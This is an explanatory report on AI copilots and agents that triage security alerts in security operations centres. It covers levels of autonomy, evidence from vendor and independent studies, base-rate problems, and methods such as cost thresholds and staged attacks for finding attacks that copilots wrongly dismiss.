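# AI copilots in security operations centres: performance on common alerts and on rare, serious incidents

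## What does a security operations centre do, and what does an AI copilot do in it?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. Many organisations run their own SOC, others pay an outside firm, and in small businesses and local governments the work often falls to staff who also have other duties. According to MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from a US not-for-profit research company, there are thousands of SOCs and no two are organised in exactly the same way. Most organisations produce more digital records than a SOC can process, and most of the warnings that security tools raise from those records are false alarms.

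Many centres have therefore added assistants that can explain technical records in plain English. These assistants run on large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. "Copilot" usually means an assistant that explains, summarises or recommends while a human analyst decides. An agent chooses its own searches and steps, and some agents may close alerts or take action without asking each time. Vendors use both words loosely, so a product's label doesn't reliably show what it has permission to do.

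### From the detection rule to the report

In a hypothetical case, somebody signs in to an accountant's work account at three in the morning, with the right password, from a country where the company has no staff. The system that checks passwords logs the sign-in and sends a copy of the log entry to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, the searchable store in which analysts investigate. The US intelligence agency NSA (2025) describes SIEM systems as tools that collect, aggregate and correlate log data. The centre's engineers or a vendor have written a detection rule for a condition such as "first successful sign-in from a new country". The sign-in meets that condition, so the rule creates an alert.

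An alert is only a notice that something may be wrong. An intruder using a stolen password could set off an alert about a login from an unexpected country, but so could an employee who is on holiday, on a business trip or using a privacy service that routes traffic through another country.

The next step is triage, the first decision on whether to dismiss the alert or escalate it for deeper investigation. Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs in the SOC*, report that analysts usually make a quick judgement of whether the alert matters, check for related signals, gather context, and then weigh the evidence of a break-in before deciding whether to escalate. They typically follow a runbook, a written procedure for that type of alert. For the accountant's sign-in, the runbook might tell the analyst to look up her past sign-ins, check whether she is travelling, and search the SIEM for other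 activity from the same internet address. Suppose the search finds one failed sign-in from that address for each of two hundred colleagues. The analyst escalates the alert because this pattern is typical of a password spray, in which an attacker tries one common password on many accounts to avoid locking any of them.

Centres usually divide their analysts into tiers. At eSentire, the security firm whose staff Singh and colleagues studied, tier 1 analysts handle initial triage and pass on the complex cases. Tier 2 analysts do advanced log analysis and digital forensics, and tier 3 includes the people who oversee major incidents. Whoever picks up the accountant's case must now find out what the intruder did after getting in. Some of the evidence is in her mailbox, where a new rule that forwards or hides messages would suggest preparations for payment fraud. More may be on her laptop. Endpoint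 detection and response (EDR) software runs on individual machines, records which programs start which others, and can cut a machine off from the network. MITRE rates endpoint data as generally more informative than network traffic for detecting and confirming intrusions.

If the break-in is real, the team moves to containment, which means stopping the attack from spreading. Here the team disables the account, ends its open sessions and perhaps isolates the laptop. Many centres script such steps in a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) system, which runs a fixed sequence, called a playbook, when someone or something triggers it. The team then writes a report covering what happened, which accounts and data the intruder reached, and its response. Managers need this report, and sometimes a regulator does too. If the account's owner had simply signed in while on holiday, the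 team would have written a line or two and perhaps adjusted the rule.

### The same alert with a copilot

Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes what one such system does between the alert and the verdict. The agent is part of Google's SIEM product. By default it covers sign-in logs from Microsoft's and Okta's identity systems, so it would cover the accountant's alert. It waits five minutes after the alert by default, to let late events arrive. It then checks the alert's details and metadata for signs of harmless activity, and ends the investigation if it rates the alert as low risk.

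Otherwise it gathers several kinds of evidence at once. It checks internet addresses, domains and file fingerprints against Google's databases of known malicious ones. It looks up when the organisation's systems first and last recorded the address, runs targeted searches of network traffic, and retrieves the tags and priority of any case the alert belongs to. If the alert involves programs, it reconstructs the process tree, the record of which program launched which, and it can explain an obscure command line in plain language. The agent then uses the results to make a new plan, runs further searches, and repeats the process.

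The analyst gets a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level, a short explanation, a timeline of the steps taken and a list of suggested next steps. Google says an investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. The system also has a volume limit, and alerts above it are not queued, so they get no automatic investigation.

Much of the information needed to resolve a sign-in alert may lie outside these sources. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists context that analysts use in decisions but that security tools often fail to connect: which systems the business most needs to protect, what sort of people use them, and which legal duties apply. Some of this is tacit knowledge that analysts have never written down. The researchers propose treating the model as an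 apprentice. The analyst checks and corrects its suggestions, and if the design works, the model learns local knowledge in the process. The proposal is a research programme supported by a preliminary case study, so the paper is better evidence that current tools lack this knowledge than that they can learn it.

*I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (Help Net Security, 2026), an article by a vendor, shows this division of labour at its best. The security firm Exaforce's platform traced suspicious activity on a customer's cloud account to a home internet address, which belonged to a workspace that employees shared. The customer's staff could then quickly confirm the explanation.

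### Four degrees of autonomy

The most limited copilots only answer questions. At eSentire, for example, 45 analysts put 3,090 usable queries to OpenAI's GPT-4 through a browser page between May 2023 and March 2024. The model had no access to the internet or to the firm's internal systems. An analyst could paste in a puzzling command and ask what it did, but the model could not look up the accountant's past sign-ins, and only a person could act on an alert.

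Google's triage agent goes a step further and recommends a verdict. It searches and reaches a conclusion on its own, but its documented output is an assessment plus advice, and its listed functions do not include closing the alert or containing the attack. Microsoft's Security Copilot has a similar feature, "guided response", which proposes steps for triage, containment and remediation. An analyst takes these steps with one click, so the decision stays with a person, at least formally.

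At the third degree, the system closes alerts itself. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts whenever a supported alert appears. If it classifies the alert as a false alarm, it marks the alert "False Positive" and resolves it without waiting for approval. If it classifies the alert as malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. In both cases it records its reasoning, which administrators can audit. According to Microsoft's May 2026 documentation, the agent was generally available for emails that staff had reported as suspicious, and in preview for a list of cloud alerts and three identity alerts. The preview covered password sprays and accounts compromised after one, but not a sign-in from a new country alone. Analysts could teach the agent from its mistakes, but only on email alerts.

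For identity alerts, the agent needs permission only to read security data and manage alerts. It cannot disable an account or make changes to a laptop. Closing an alert still matters, because people are then unlikely to look at it again. If the agent is wrong, the intruder still has access to the accountant's mailbox, and the alert is recorded as a false alarm.

The fourth degree is containment without prior approval. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports the vendor's announcement of an agent designed to contain "high-confidence" threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts on its own. Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025) describes a function in Microsoft's Defender suite, separate from the triage agent, that automatically isolates machines and disables compromised accounts during an attack. Garn's *AI in the SOC* describes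 other systems that recommend or start a limited set of response actions through a centre's existing playbooks, so the model picks a step and a fixed script carries it out.

Vendors' assurances about human control can be vague. Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations* promises that analysts keep "absolute control of critical, high-impact actions" while AI automates decision-making and remediation. *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, from the trade outlet TechInformed, notes that Google's announcement gives no detailed criteria for when a containment step needs approval, so a buyer would have to check the settings to find out.

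A centre can use several of these arrangements at once and change them over time. Most of the teams in the Help Net Security article began by requiring an analyst to approve the system's recommendations, then let it act within set limits on the types of alert where it had built up a good record. The article's author sells such systems, but the pattern fits a vendor's survey of 534 security and IT leaders, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. In that survey, 47% kept people executing or pre-approving an agent's actions, and 30% allowed high or full autonomy.

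### Two kinds of error

A system that sorts alerts can mistake harmless activity for an attack (a false positive) or a real attack for harmless activity (a false negative, or missed attack). The invented counts below show a copilot's verdicts on 1,000 alerts, 20 of which come from real attacks.

| Copilot's verdict | Real attack | Harmless activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 16 | 34 | 50 |
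| Close | 4 | 946 | 950 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the copilot catches, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks, here 16 of 50, or 32%. Raising one tends to lower the other. A copilot that escalated all 1,000 alerts would have perfect recall but a precision of 2%, and the analysts would still have to review every alert.

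A single accuracy figure does not show this. The copilot in the table gives the right verdict on 962 alerts, or 96.2%, but one that closed every alert unread would score 98%, because only 2% of alerts belong to real attacks (the base rate).

The centre also discovers the two kinds of error differently. An analyst reviews the 34 false positives and loses some time before finding that they are false. Unless somebody goes back over closed alerts, the centre learns of the four missed attacks only when the attacker sets off another rule or does visible damage.

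Product labels can add to the confusion. When Microsoft's agent marks an alert "False Positive", it means that the detection rule raised an alarm over nothing. If the agent is wrong about that, its own error is a false negative.

### Rare, unfamiliar and harmful

An incident can be rare, novel or serious without being the other two, though people often use the words interchangeably. Rarity depends on how often the centre has had such a case. Novelty depends on how far the case is from the text the model was trained on and from the examples and instructions it has at hand. Seriousness depends on how much harm would follow if the centre missed or mishandled the incident.

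An event that is rare in security operations centres may still be described in an AI model's training data, and a common one may be missing from it. In 2014 attackers whom investigators tied to North Korea wiped Sony Pictures' systems and stole unreleased films and employee records. Most centres will never face an attack like it, but so many people have written about it that the training data of a model trained on public text very probably includes descriptions of it. In contrast, a company's home-made backup script may set off the same alert every night, but it won't be in any model's training data.

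An event can also be rare, alarming and harmless. In November 2011 an Illinois state intelligence centre reported that someone in Russia had broken into the control system of a rural water district and burned out a pump. A repairman had found a Russian internet address in the logs, next to the sign-on of a contractor named Jim Mimlitz. The press reported it as possibly the first successful cyberattack on US infrastructure. ICS-CERT, the federal team for industrial systems, visited the site, analysed all available data and found no evidence of an intrusion (*Illinois Water Pump Failure Report*, 2011). Mimlitz had been on a family holiday in Russia that June, five months before the pump failed, when the water district phoned and asked him to check some data. He told the Associated Press (2011) that he could have cleared the matter up at once if investigators had phoned him at the start. The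 case resembled the accountant's alert but had an innocent explanation. Because no log recorded that explanation, even a copilot that could search the water district's records perfectly would have found the Russian address without learning about the holiday.

The US State Department had the opposite experience in June 2023, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The department's SOC had written its own rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to raise alerts from a mailbox-access log. On 16 June, a day after the SOC had noticed anomalies in access to its mail systems, the rule produced several alerts. The activity could have passed for normal, and the rule had given false positives before. An analyst or a copilot relying on that record could reasonably have closed the alerts.

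The department investigated instead and contacted Microsoft the same day. Storm-0558, a hacking group that the Board linked to the Chinese government, had triggered the alerts. It had been forging sign-in tokens with a stolen Microsoft key and had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft first assumed an ordinary cause, such as stolen passwords or compromised devices, and did not discover the forged tokens until 26 June. The alert was of a familiar type despite the extraordinary method behind it, and it gave little hint of the attack's scale. At triage, the department rated the event as moderate. Microsoft's investigation later identified 21 more affected organisations.

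## Which everyday tasks do copilots do well?

Most SOC work is more ordinary than the State Department's case. Analysts spend much of a shift working out what a command does, looking up sign-ins and writing notes on alerts that turn out to be harmless. Copilots can help with all of these tasks, and analysts who have one choose to use it for them. It is harder to say how much time or accuracy a centre gains, because most figures come from companies that sell the tools and several studies had no fair comparison group.

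### A background investigator in 2026

Some of the newest figures come from *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026), which Microsoft published in May 2026. Both researchers work for Microsoft. The paper describes an agent that runs in the background for tens of thousands of organisations that use the company's Defender security suite. When an incident already has alerts, the agent looks for parts of the attack that no detection rule caught and writes a new alert if it finds any, but it doesn't triage alerts.

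Much of this is searching that an analyst would otherwise do by hand. The agent starts from the users, machines and internet addresses in the incident's alerts. A language model picks which tables of log data to search and how far back to go. The agent then groups repetitive records, picks out newly found accounts or machines that look relevant, searches again, and arranges the results in a timeline. Next, the model drafts questions to test different explanations, including innocent ones, and searches the timeline for evidence on each. The median incident produced 3,456 raw records, which the agent condensed to 887 lines. A job covering a single incident took a median of 28 minutes, and the median model cost per investigation was about two dollars.

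Over 120 days, customers at 208 organisations graded 1,088 of the agent's alerts and judged 871 of them correct, a precision of 80.1%. Precision was lowest, at 72.9%, for the stage at which an intruder first gets in. Freitas and Gharib explain that early signs come with little context and can resemble harmless but unusual sign-ins. The accountant's alert is hard to judge for the same reason. Customers chose which alerts to grade, so precision on the ungraded ones could be higher or lower. The figures also exclude attacks for which the agent raised no alert.

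The live results came from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The researchers tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, only offline, on ten complex incidents. They removed all the alerts for one stage of an attack and checked whether the agent could rediscover that stage from the raw logs. With GPT-5.4, 97% of the agent's findings were correct (precision), and it found 66% of the hidden activity (recall). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.78, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4.1.

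When the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge each line of the timeline separately, without planning an investigation, the score fell to 0.52. In this small test of ten incidents, the investigation procedure affected the score more than the change of model did.

### What analysts ask for

Singh and colleagues studied which jobs analysts at eSentire gave a copilot when they were free to choose. The 45 participants, 24 of them tier 1 analysts, volunteered after an announcement on the firm's internal chat. They used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the study is more useful as a record of what analysts wanted than of what models can do. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supported the research.

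Analysts asked most often about commands (31% of queries), typically pasting one in and asking what it did. In another 22% of queries, they wanted help with writing, and asked the model to correct their grammar, rephrase an incident description or "make this better". Code, scripts and regular expressions (patterns for searching text such as logs) made up 11%. The rest covered many less common subjects, including malware, email rules and unfamiliar software. A few of the longer conversations seem to have been about CVs or performance reviews. The researchers could match 93% of the queries to a task, skill or area of knowledge in NICE, a US framework that describes cybersecurity jobs.

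The exchanges were short. The average query was 25 words long, and 41% of interactions were single queries. The researchers grouped the rest into 532 conversations, of which 57% contained two queries and 18% contained three. Half of the two-query conversations ended within about two minutes. An analyst might ask about one command and then the next, or ask for a better paragraph and then a shorter one.

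Use grew from fewer than ten queries a day in the summer of 2023 to more than thirty in early 2024, though a few people accounted for much of it. One analyst sent about 600 queries, and the researchers classed 34 of the 45 analysts as light users.

Only about 4% of queries asked for a verdict, such as whether a file was malicious. Among the queries about commands, the share was 3%, and just seven analysts sent them. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used GPT-4 to understand evidence and made the decisions themselves. That may be right, but analysts also had little reason to ask for a verdict, because GPT-4 could see only what they pasted in and eSentire barred them from pasting in confidential data.

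An explanation of a command can also influence whether an analyst thinks the command is malicious, even if they asked only what it does. When analysts asked about a command, GPT-4 often pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps.

The study measured analysts' use of GPT-4. The researchers read its answers for context but did not grade them, and they had no data on whether investigations became faster or more accurate. Thirteen analysts stopped using the model after a month or two, one of them after two wrong answers in a row and another after it refused a request. Two others kept using it for months after apparent errors, which suggests they found it useful enough to tolerate some mistakes.

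### Decoding a suspicious command

Suppose the EDR software on the accountant's laptop raises an alert about this command:

```
powershell.exe -NoProfile -WindowStyle Hidden -EncodedCommand dwBoAG8AYQBtAGkA
```

PowerShell is a Windows tool for running commands and scripts. A copilot can explain the line in a few seconds. The first option skips the user's own start-up settings, and the second keeps the window off the screen. The text at the end is a command in Base64, which writes any data as ordinary characters. The decoded command is `whoami`, which prints the name of the account running it.

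The analyst should first check the decoding with an ordinary decoding program, which gives the correct result every time. A language model that decodes without running such a program can produce a plausible but wrong answer, especially with a long string. It's also worth checking that the log holds the whole command, because some systems cut long ones short.

Even a perfect explanation of the command doesn't establish whether it is part of an attack. `whoami` does no damage, and administrators use it in scripts, but intruders also run it just after getting into a machine to find out whose account they control. The hidden window and the encoding make the command more suspicious, but some legitimate management software uses both.

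The analyst therefore has to find out what launched PowerShell. If the company's management software ran the same command on 300 laptops in the same minute, the command is probably routine, and the IT department can confirm that it scheduled the job. If Microsoft Word launched PowerShell just after the accountant opened an attachment, the analyst should suspect an intruder and look at what ran next.

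An agent with access to the EDR records could retrieve the process tree and count the laptops, but it might have no way of knowing whether anyone in IT had approved the job.

### Why frequent alerts suit a copilot

A language model does well on the first part of this example for reasons that apply to many frequent alerts. Manuals, forum posts and published accounts of attacks discuss PowerShell's options at length, so the model's training data very probably contains many explanations like the one the analyst needs. One search finds the command and a second finds the program that launched it, so the model doesn't have to connect hundreds of records. The analyst can also check the answer faster than they could have worked it out. These reasons are inferences from how language models learn, and none of the studies here tested them separately.

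Past cases can supply some of the information that public text lacks. If analysts have closed the home-made backup script's alert on fifty nights, a system with access to those decisions has some evidence for how to handle the next one.

Microsoft's guided response feature works in this way. An earlier paper by the same Microsoft researchers, *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024), explains that the feature searches up to 180 days of the organisation's own incidents and shows the analyst up to five similar ones. It looks first for incidents in which the same detection rules raised alerts, then for ones with similar features. Microsoft's security experts checked suggestions for 1,000 incidents and found 94% of the suggestions relevant. Suggestions were worse for organisations with little history and for large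 incidents with hundreds of alerts, which the paper attributes to the rarity of such incidents. A language model that relies on retrieving past cases would presumably have the same weakness.

Guided response also suggests a grade for each incident: "true positive", "false positive" or "benign positive", a loosely defined grade for harmless or merely informational activity. Microsoft sells the feature under the Copilot name, but the grades come from a random forest, not a language model. A random forest is an older kind of machine learning in which many decision trees vote. Microsoft retrains the model every week on incidents that customers' analysts have graded. The results for one region were as follows.

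| Analysts' grade | Model: true positive | Model: benign positive | Model: false positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 929 | 170 | 50 | 1,149 |
| Benign positive | 62 | 4,748 | 45 | 4,855 |
| False positive | 66 | 221 | 2,869 | 3,156 |

The model agreed with the analysts on 93% of all incidents. It did best on the most common grade, matching 98% of the benign positives, compared with 91% of the false positives and 81% of the true positives. Freitas and Gharib say the model rarely graded a real attack as harmless, doing so in 2.4% of all 9,160 incidents. Those 220 incidents were 19% of the 1,149 real attacks. Some of these errors may come from customers disagreeing about what counts as a benign positive, since the model graded only 50 of the 220 as false positives.

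In live use, Microsoft shows a suggested grade only when the model is confident enough to meet a target of 90% precision, which happens for 41% of incidents. In offline tests, the feature's choice among three containment actions almost always matched what analysts had done. In 2024 the researchers thought that a system acting without a person would need about 99% confidence, which often made full automation impractical.

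All these grades come from customers' analysts. If an analyst wrongly closed an alert and the model recommends closing it too, the evaluation counts the model as correct. The agreement rates that vendors advertise have the same problem. Microsoft also reports that 89% of user responses to the recommendations were positive. It did not compare analysts with and without the feature, so the paper contains no estimate of time saved.

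### Do analysts become faster or more accurate?

In *Generative AI in Live Operations*, five Microsoft researchers (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) looked for such gains in the records of customers that adopted Security Copilot. Adoption was associated with 22.88% fewer alerts per incident, which could mean that analysts were stopping attacks earlier. It was also associated with analysts taking 18.38% less time to classify alerts about possible leaks of sensitive data, although this figure covers only alerts that they judged to be real and classified in Microsoft's web portal.

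The most striking result, a 68.44% fall in the chance that a team would have to reopen a closed incident, depended on how the researchers filtered the data. Without the filtering, the fall was 18.90% and was not statistically significant. A reopened incident often means that somebody closed it too soon, so the larger fall would be an important gain.

The study did not assign organisations to Copilot at random. Those that bought it may have had larger budgets or better staff, or may have been reorganising their SOC at the same time, and any of these could produce the same pattern. Bono and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show cause and effect because of such hidden differences. Microsoft is less careful in its marketing brochure, where it states that Copilot "reduces" alerts per incident by 23%. It also cites a 30% reduction in the average time to resolve an incident, from an earlier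 company study that was also observational.

Random assignment deals with this problem because chance decides who gets the tool, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike. Microsoft used it in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), where half the participants had Copilot as well as the usual administration tools. On average, the Copilot group was 34.53% more accurate and took 29.79% less time, which is good evidence that Copilot caused the improvement on those tasks. However, the participants were IT administrators doing tasks such as managing device and access policies, so the gains may not carry over to a SOC. Microsoft also tested its phishing agent this way in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025).

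The Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry body, benchmarked an agent from Dropzone AI that investigates alerts on its own. It randomly assigned 148 people who work in SOCs and incident response to use either the agent or two conventional tools, Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel (Virtualization Review, *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'*, 2025). Everyone investigated the same two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to files in Amazon's cloud storage and the other about failed sign-ins that suggested credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords on many accounts.

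| Simulated alert | Accuracy with the agent | Accuracy without it | Faster with the agent by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud storage access | 97% | 86% | 45% |
| Failed sign-ins | 85% | 81% | 61% |

The organisers also scored how many of seven key investigative steps each person completed. From the first alert to the second, the score fell by 29% in the group with conventional tools and by 16% in the group with the agent. The organisers attributed the difference to fatigue, although two alerts are a short test of fatigue. Both groups were about equally confident in their findings, at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale.

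The size of the accuracy gain is unclear. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) gives a headline improvement of 22–29%, but the scores in the table differ by 11 and 4 percentage points, or about 13% and 5% in relative terms. The figures for speed do agree.

Dropzone AI's press release, *First-ever benchmark study shows AI-assisted SOC analysts deliver faster, more accurate* (2025), calls the study "independent" and also announces it as a partnership between the two organisations. Neither organisation's announcement states who paid. Participants were randomly assigned, so the benchmark is still fair evidence that the agent made people faster on these two alerts, despite the vendor's financial interest. But the organisers chose the alerts with the vendor, and both were of familiar types. Both had also already gone through triage, so participants had to confirm a malicious finding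 rather than pick out one real attack from hundreds of harmless alerts.

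## How can a team tell whether a copilot is missing attacks?

A centre can't simply count the attacks its copilot has wrongly dismissed, because it has no list of them. Easily collected figures, such as accuracy or agreement with analysts, can stay high even when the copilot misses most attacks, because so few alerts come from attacks.

### The base-rate problem

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson explained the problem for the automatic detectors of the time. He began with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Among a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are ill, but also 1% of the healthy, or 9,999 people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

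Axelsson then imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even a detector that flagged all 20 would have to limit false alarms to about one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and he expected that staff would have stopped paying attention by that point.

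A copilot usually judges alerts that detection rules have already picked out of raw logs, but attacks are still rare among them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how engineers narrow detection rules over time, cites measurements from a working SOC that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% came from true attacks. Another 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% from rules that correctly matched activity with a legitimate business reason.

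Suppose a centre gets 10,000 alerts in a day and 10 of them come from attacks, ten times the measured rate. Its copilot escalates 90% of the attack alerts (its recall) and 5% of the harmless ones.

| Copilot's verdict | Real attack | Harmless activity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 9 | 500 | 509 |
| Close | 1 | 9,490 | 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Analysts receive about 509 alerts, of which 9 are real. The copilot misses one attack, and 99.99% of its dismissals are correct. That last figure is weak evidence of safety, because 99.95% of dismissals would still be correct if the copilot caught only half of the attacks. Treating it as strong evidence is what Axelsson called the base-rate fallacy in reverse. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, since this copilot scores about 95% and one that closed every alert would score 99.9%.

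In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model closed about 90% of the false positives in a test queue, cutting them from 32.7 a day to about three. It also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that contained evidence of an attack. One attack can set off several alerts, so a team can lose an alert and still see the attack. But 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection stage had caught disappeared from the queue completely, and recall fell from 53% to between 30% and 37%. A centre that tracked only the number of false positives would not have noticed these losses.

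### Why agreement with analysts isn't recall

Stellar Cyber, a security vendor, announced in 2026 that its automatic triage system had reached the same verdict as human analysts on 99.7% of 138,475 alerts during 124 days of customer trials. The remaining 0.3% is about 415 alerts. Neither the announcement nor Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) gives the number of missed attacks among them, which could be anywhere from none, if the system only escalated harmless alerts, to all 415.

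Even the figure of 415 is uncertain. According to Help Net Security, the system closed 8,047 alerts, 64% of all its verdicts, and escalated 1,875. That implies about 12,600 verdicts, so the system and the analysts may have differed on only 38. The announcement applies the same 64% to all 138,475 alerts. Its text also makes clear that the system escalated 15% of all alerts, but the heading above reads "15% of True Positives escalated", which would mean that the system missed 85% of real attacks.

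If the analysts were always right, these numbers limit how many attacks the system could have missed. Fifteen per cent of 138,475 is about 20,800 escalated alerts. If all of those were real and all 415 disagreements were misses, the system caught 98% of the alerts that analysts considered real. But Stellar Cyber's product documentation, *Alert Auto Triage*, defines a true positive as either malicious or policy-violating activity, so a breach of company policy counts as much as an intruder on a central server. The 415 alerts could easily include every serious incident in the trials.

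Analysts can also be wrong, and an attack that both the analyst and the system dismiss counts as agreement, as with the customer grades in Microsoft's studies. Seeing the system's verdict first may also influence analysts, and the announcement doesn't say whether they made their decisions without it. The documentation recommends that analysts prioritise alerts marked "True Positive" or "Inconclusive" and regularly review "False Positive" verdicts. Prioritising this way is a reasonable use of their time, but it leaves dismissals with less scrutiny.

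CrowdStrike, another vendor, reports that its Charlotte AI system agreed with the firm's own expert analysts on more than 98% of triage decisions, "demonstrating its accuracy". The firm developed the system closely with that team and trained it on millions of real triage decisions. High agreement may therefore mainly show that the system has learned the team's habits, including any bad ones.

A paper by the company's researchers is more informative. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 388,336 alerts from Windows machines, all labelled malicious or benign by people. Analysts said they would be comfortable with alerts being closed automatically if 98% of those closed were benign. The researchers chose a confidence cut-off that met this target on two weeks of validation data. In the following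 week's test data, only 90.8% of closed alerts were benign, so about one in 11 was malicious, compared with one in 50 at the target rate.

CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage*, a blog post about the paper, gives the 98% figure but leaves out the fall. It also advertises a "recall" of 64.8%, which is the share of harmless alerts that the system could close with high confidence. The equivalent figure for malicious alerts, 53.0%, is the share it could confidently move up the queue. A centre worried about missed attacks needs to know the share of attacks that the system kept open, which neither figure measures.

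### When is it worth dismissing an alert?

Whether one wrong dismissal in 50 is acceptable depends on what a miss costs. Let R be the cost of a review, M the cost of a missed attack, and p the probability that an alert comes from an attack. A review costs R whatever the analyst finds. A dismissal costs nothing if the alert is harmless and M if it isn't, so its average cost is p × M. Dismissing the alert is cheaper only if

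p < R / M

M is the extra harm from missing the attack instead of catching it at triage, assuming a review would catch it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use R / (R + M) because they count the effort of a review only when the alert turns out to be harmless. With their example values of 1 for a false alarm and 10 for a miss, the threshold is 9.1%, compared with 10% under the simpler rule. When M is thousands of times larger than R, the two thresholds are almost identical.

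Estimates of review time vary. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automated investigation, reports 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert, while Khanna and colleagues assume about an hour. The table below assumes 20 minutes at $75 an hour, or $25 per review. The wage and the costs of a missed attack are invented.

| Missed attack | Assumed cost | Dismiss only if the chance of an attack is below |
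|---|---|---|
| Nuisance software on one laptop | $5,000 | 1 in 200 |
| A fraudulent payment | $50,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Ransomware across the company | $5 million | 1 in 200,000 |

On the illustrative day, the average closed alert had about a 1 in 9,500 chance of being an attack. Closing such an alert is sensible if the likely harm is a fraudulent payment, but not if the likely harm is company-wide ransomware. Reviewing all 9,491 closed alerts would cost about $237,000 and find one attack, so the review would be worthwhile only if that attack would cost more.

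The same rule gives a rough check on the 98% target that CrowdStrike's analysts accepted. If one closed alert in 50 is malicious and a review takes an hour, closing the alerts without review saves money only if the average miss costs less than 50 hours of an analyst's time. A miss may cost less than that if it is nuisance software, but it costs far more if it is an intruder stealing customer records.

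To use the rule, a centre needs calibrated probabilities. If a system gives each of 1,000 alerts a 1% chance of being an attack, about ten of them should turn out to be attacks. Language models don't reliably produce probabilities like these. Khanna and colleagues found that once their model had written out its reasoning, it gave its verdict a probability of almost 100%, whether or not the verdict was correct. They had to train a second model to estimate the chance that the first was right. When they used a model without that training instead, the system could not confidently close or prioritise any alerts at the precision analysts wanted.

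Chowdhury and Tanvir used a public set of network records to simulate the effect of poor confidence scores. Escalating only alerts with an uncalibrated score of at least 0.7 led to many more missed attacks. Calibrated scores with a cost-based threshold greatly reduced the total cost of errors. No analysts took part, so the study shows the effect of the decision rule but not how people would respond to the scores.

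Few centres could verify a probability as low as 1 in 200,000, because they would need to know the true cause of millions of alerts. A low score from the copilot is therefore weak grounds for closing the types of alert that could be the first sign of a disaster.

### Why spot checks rarely find a miss

Having an analyst re-examine a random sample of closed alerts is a slow way to find missed attacks. On the illustrative day, one of the 9,491 closed alerts is an attack. A sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of including it, and reviewing the sample takes 33 hours at 20 minutes per alert. If the copilot missed one attack alert every day and the centre repeated this check daily, it would need more than nine months for a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them. The reviewer would still have to recognise it. At the measured base rate of 0.01%, the search would take about ten times as long.

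A clean sample also doesn't distinguish a good copilot from a bad one. If recall were 50%, five attacks would be among the closed alerts, and a sample of 100 would contain none of them on about 95% of days. If recall were 90%, the sample would contain no attacks on 99% of days.

Spot checks are more useful for finding mistakes that a copilot repeats. If it closes every alert from one rule because it misreads a field in the log, checking a few of those alerts should reveal the problem. A team can also improve its chances of finding mistakes by sampling more heavily from critical systems or low-confidence verdicts.

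Elastic, which sells search and security software, describes a similar routine. Its team compares the AI agent's verdict on each alert with the reason the analyst chose for closing it, tracks the disagreements on a dashboard, and uses them to improve the agent's instructions. This is a good way to find errors that analysts have noticed, but not errors that the analyst and the agent both made.

### How many staged attacks are enough?

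To measure recall, the share of attacks that the copilot catches, a team needs attacks it already knows about, and the most practical way to get them is to stage them. With the organisation's permission, a tester tries common passwords on test accounts or runs an intruder's usual commands on a spare laptop. The team then checks whether the copilot escalates the resulting alerts. Axelsson likewise defined a detector's detection rate by testing it on scenarios known to be intrusions.

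Some staged attacks won't trigger an alert, so the copilot never receives them. The team should count these separately, as failures of the detection rules rather than of the copilot. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, the detection stage missed 47% of the attacks, so they never reached the triage model.

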